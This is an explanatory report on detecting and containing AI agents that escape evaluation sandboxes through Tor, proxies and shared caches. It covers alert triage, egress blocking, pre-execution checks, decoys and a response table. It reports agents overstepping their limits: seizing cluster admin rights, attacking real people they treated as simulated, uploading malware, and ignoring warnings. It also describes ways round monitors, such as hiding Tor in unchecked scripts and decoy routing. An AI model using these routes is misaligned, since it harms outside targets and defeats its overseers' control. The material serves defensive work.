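An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had turned the package proxy into a shared message board. According to Green, an internal team saw an agent posting there in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents sent so much traffic that the proxy crashed. It then rebuilt the server without fixing a weeks-old flaw in the Linux kernel. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of its research clusters.

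Anthropic has admitted, in a passage quoted by the blogger Alderson, that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers can easily fall into this habit when few alerts are real. If 1 alert in 100 is real, a reviewer who dismisses every alert is right 99 percent of the time.

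A Tor alert should go to someone on the security team who can cut the connection and to the person running the evaluation, because the security team may not know whether the task involves visiting an onion service. The person running the evaluation wants the run to finish, so they shouldn't be able to dismiss the alert alone.

How quickly they need to act depends on what might be leaving. In an hour at 10 Mbit/s, a sandbox can send

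$$\frac{10^7 \times 3{,}600}{8} = 4.5 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 4.5 \text{ GB}$$

That is less than 0.5% of a terabyte of model weights, but enough for a million copies of a 4 KB key file. If the alert comes promptly, responding within an hour can stop the theft of a large model but not of a credential.

The best way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the sandbox. Willison describes a product that gives the agent's code a placeholder instead of an API key. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key only in requests to the service the key is for. An agent that sent the placeholder out through Tor would leak nothing useful.

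#### What to freeze

The operator should cut the sandbox's egress first, because that stops the transfer and leaves the evidence in place. It should then pause the virtual machine and the program that runs the agent, because the agent might otherwise continue through another tool. Shutting the machine down immediately would erase its memory, which may hold a script that the agent never saved to disk. Deleting a disposable sandbox would destroy the disk too.

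While everything is paused, the operator can copy the memory, the disk, the transcript, and the process, DNS and flow logs. It should also save that day's Tor consensuses in case the archive is incomplete.

Related runs need to stop too. AISI halted all of them in July, before it knew that agents in separate runs had been sharing a GitHub account. Pausing a sandbox doesn't close accounts or revoke access tokens that the agent left elsewhere, so the operator should list these from the transcript and contact the services involved.

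### Checking an action before it runs

Checking each action before it runs can prevent harm that a later alert could only limit. The program that runs the agent sends each proposed command to a second model or a set of rules, and runs the command only if it passes. Anthropic deployed such a check for its cyber evaluations after hacking incidents involving Claude. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, a classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

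A later review of the logs may not reveal an attack. In an example from Anthropic, a poisoned document steers an agent into sending data through a permitted service, and the log contains only a successful, authorized request. Operators may also be unable to monitor a sandbox live. Companies that use Anthropic's Cowork product can't see inside its virtual machine with their usual security software and have to retrieve the event logs afterwards.

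Checks before execution miss things too. Anthropic says the one in its coding agent catches about 83 percent of overeager actions. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger says he found an attack that gets past this check 80 percent of the time. In a few of his runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the check blocked the command. An operator should therefore have a person ready to step in when a check blocks something, and a way to stop the sandbox from outside.

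False alarms matter more here than in a log, because each one interrupts the work. AISI's July runs averaged about 1,700 messages. Suppose half of those were commands and a check wrongly blocked 1 command in 1,000, at random. The share of harmless runs with at least one wrongful block would be

$$1 - 0.999^{850} \approx 0.57$$

If every block ended the task, more than half of the harmless runs would fail.

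Cyber evaluations are especially hard to check because, according to AISI's technical report, permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. Deciding whether a command installs or starts Tor is easier, because it doesn't depend on who the target is. An agent can still start Tor from inside a script that the check doesn't examine, so the operator also needs a block at the gateway.

### What AISI changed after July

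AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced that it had made these changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described this as the first phase of a longer effort.

AISI staff now have to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default, and AISI committed to giving its cyber ranges the kind of fine-grained network controls it already used elsewhere. Another change is monitoring that can flag or block an action while an evaluation is running. According to The Hacker News, AISI planned to have a second model review each action before it runs. AISI also now wants evaluation designers to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to check that each task can be solved by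 the intended route.

Whether the network controls would have prevented the July attack depends on how AISI had written them. The agents were supposed to download tools, and many tools are on GitHub. If AISI had approved only github.com, the Tor connection would have failed, but an agent that managed to get an account could still have opened the malicious pull request. To prevent that, AISI would have needed to allow downloads from GitHub and refuse sign-ups, logins and uploads. The blocked Tor connection could still have triggered an alert, perhaps before the agent had contacted anyone.

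### What a decoy can teach

*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) notes that security researchers run suspicious software in sandboxes to observe what it tries to do. A decoy lets an operator observe an agent in the same way. If an agent tries to register on a code-hosting site, the operator can send the request to a simulated copy, a step that could have spared two real maintainers in July. The operator can then see whether the agent creates one account and gets on with its task, or invents supporters and uploads malware.

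Diverting Tor traffic is harder than diverting a web request. A Tor client checks each relay's identity keys, so an imitation relay can't replace a real one. The operator could build a private Tor network and supply a client that trusts it, but an agent that downloads the official client will get one that trusts the real directory authorities. It is more practical to block Tor and simulate the destination site, so that the agent's direct request reaches the decoy. For an HTTPS site, the sandbox image also needs the operator's certificate.

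A canary is a much simpler decoy, an item that no legitimate task needs, such as a password that opens nothing. Any attempt to use it triggers an alert. Anthropic used a canary after an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt. In 25 retries of the prompt, Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials 24 times. Staff then discussed the prompt on Slack, which some of the company's agents read, so they added a recognizable string to the thread to detect whether any agent had picked it up.

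#### Delay and doubt

A full decoy takes time to build, and the operator has to keep a suspicious run going to observe it. An agent that finds a gap in the simulation may reach a real service.

The agent may also suspect a decoy, as GPT-6 Astra often did in AISI's simulated challenges. If it does, its behavior is a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

The opposite mistake, taking something real for a simulation, is more dangerous. In the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the company had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, and it attacked real companies that it took to be part of the exercise. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 also kept finding reasons to treat real people as simulated. An agent that has learned to expect decoys would have another reason to make this mistake.

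The agent would also have less reason to believe a warning. Mythos 5 often continued its attack even when AISI told it that its target was a real person. An operator that often deceives its agents could make such warnings even less effective, although no published experiment appears to have tested this.

A model's weights normally stay the same during a run, so encountering a single decoy doesn't retrain it. Knowledge of the decoy can still reach later runs if a developer trains on the transcript, if the agent keeps notes between runs, or if a published description ends up in later training data. An operator that uses decoys should therefore keep the transcripts out of training.

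A replay against simulated websites usually provides the same information as a live decoy, with less risk. It exposes nobody outside, and a flaw in the simulation ruins only that replay rather than the whole investigation. A live decoy is more useful when someone outside is directing the agent through injected instructions, because a replay can't reproduce how that person would respond.

#### The other meaning of decoy routing

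In censorship research, "decoy routing" is a way around internet blocking, not a way to divert suspicious traffic to a decoy. *Decoy Routing*, by Karlin, Ellard and colleagues, introduced the method in 2011. The user deceives the censor by connecting to any permitted website, which serves as the decoy, and hiding a signal in the connection. Equipment at a cooperating internet provider along the route recognizes the signal and passes the traffic to a blocked site. *Conjure*, by Frolov, Wampler and colleagues, uses the newer name, "refraction networking".

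If an agent used this technique, its operator would be in the censor's position and would log only a connection to an approved website. The technique works only when the traffic crosses a participating provider. An intercepting proxy would probably defeat it, because the proxy opens its own connection to the website and wouldn't reproduce the hidden signal.

### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

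Some experts doubt that ordinary sandboxes can hold a capable agent. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes someone who tested GPT 5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine and concluded that off-the-shelf ones have too many parts an agent can exploit, including the display. Green, quoted by Willison, describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Hardening each sandbox wouldn't have closed that channel, because every agent was allowed to use the cache.

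In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for better alignment and stronger containment. The signatories want organisations to start by keeping cyber-capable models off the internet altogether. They also propose an international body to set standards for less restrictive sandboxes and record containment failures.

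The usual reply is that most of these failures came from badly configured sandboxes. Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. His company has a commercial interest in sandboxes, but Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, made a similar point. He thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped the same way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

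The public record mostly supports this reply. Anthropic attributed its first three incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside company, and OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration for a second incident of its own. AISI had left its internet access open on purpose. The Hugging Face case is mixed, because the agents used previously unknown flaws, but the proxy they took over had far more internet access than it needed. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens finds the companies' explanations plausible but says the public can't fully verify them.

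Sandboxing alone would not be enough even if every failure had been a misconfiguration, because people keep making such mistakes. AISI built a new cyber range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router in the range was still misconfigured. The error let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the range, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This happened within the simulated network and doesn't mean AISI's new internet controls failed. But it shows that a mistake can survive expert review, which is a good reason to back up every block with an alert.

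### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the sandbox and the strength of the signal. In the table below, a weak signal is a classifier's flag or an unexplained connection to an unlisted address. A moderate signal is a connection to the address and port of a listed guard. A strong signal is a process record showing a program sending data through a Tor client.

| Sandbox | Weak signal | Moderate signal | Strong signal |
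|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Check the gateway's rules that day | Treat any completed connection as a containment failure and stop every run behind the same gateway | The same, and preserve the machine's memory and disk |
| Default-deny egress | Log it and look for a second clue | If the gateway refused the connection, read the transcript; if not, treat it as a containment failure | Cut egress and find out how the data got past the rule |
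| Open internet, task doesn't need Tor | Log it and look for a second clue | Block the connection, pause the run and read the transcript | Cut egress, preserve the evidence, stop related runs, then replay against simulated sites |
| Open internet, task needs Tor | Log it | Allow it, and check the transcript against the task | Allow it if the destination fits the task; otherwise pause the run |
| Any sandbox that can reach private model weights | Pause the run until someone has checked it | Cut egress and check the servers that hold the weights | The same, and replace every credential the agent could have reached |

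The response can change as evidence comes in. Suppose the invented run from the earlier examples took place in a sandbox with open internet access and a task that didn't need Tor. At 14:20:05, the sandbox connected to a listed guard, which is a moderate signal. Based on the table, the gateway would block the connection and the operator would pause the run. The process log would show that the service manager had started Tor after the agent installed the package. The analyst might reasonably let the run continue with Tor still blocked, and the upload at 14:31:40 would then fail.

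If the gateway had only raised an alert, the analyst would have had 11 minutes and 35 seconds before the upload began. The upload itself is a strong signal, but a 1.2 MB file takes about a second to send at 10 Mbit/s, so the file would have left before anyone saw the signal.
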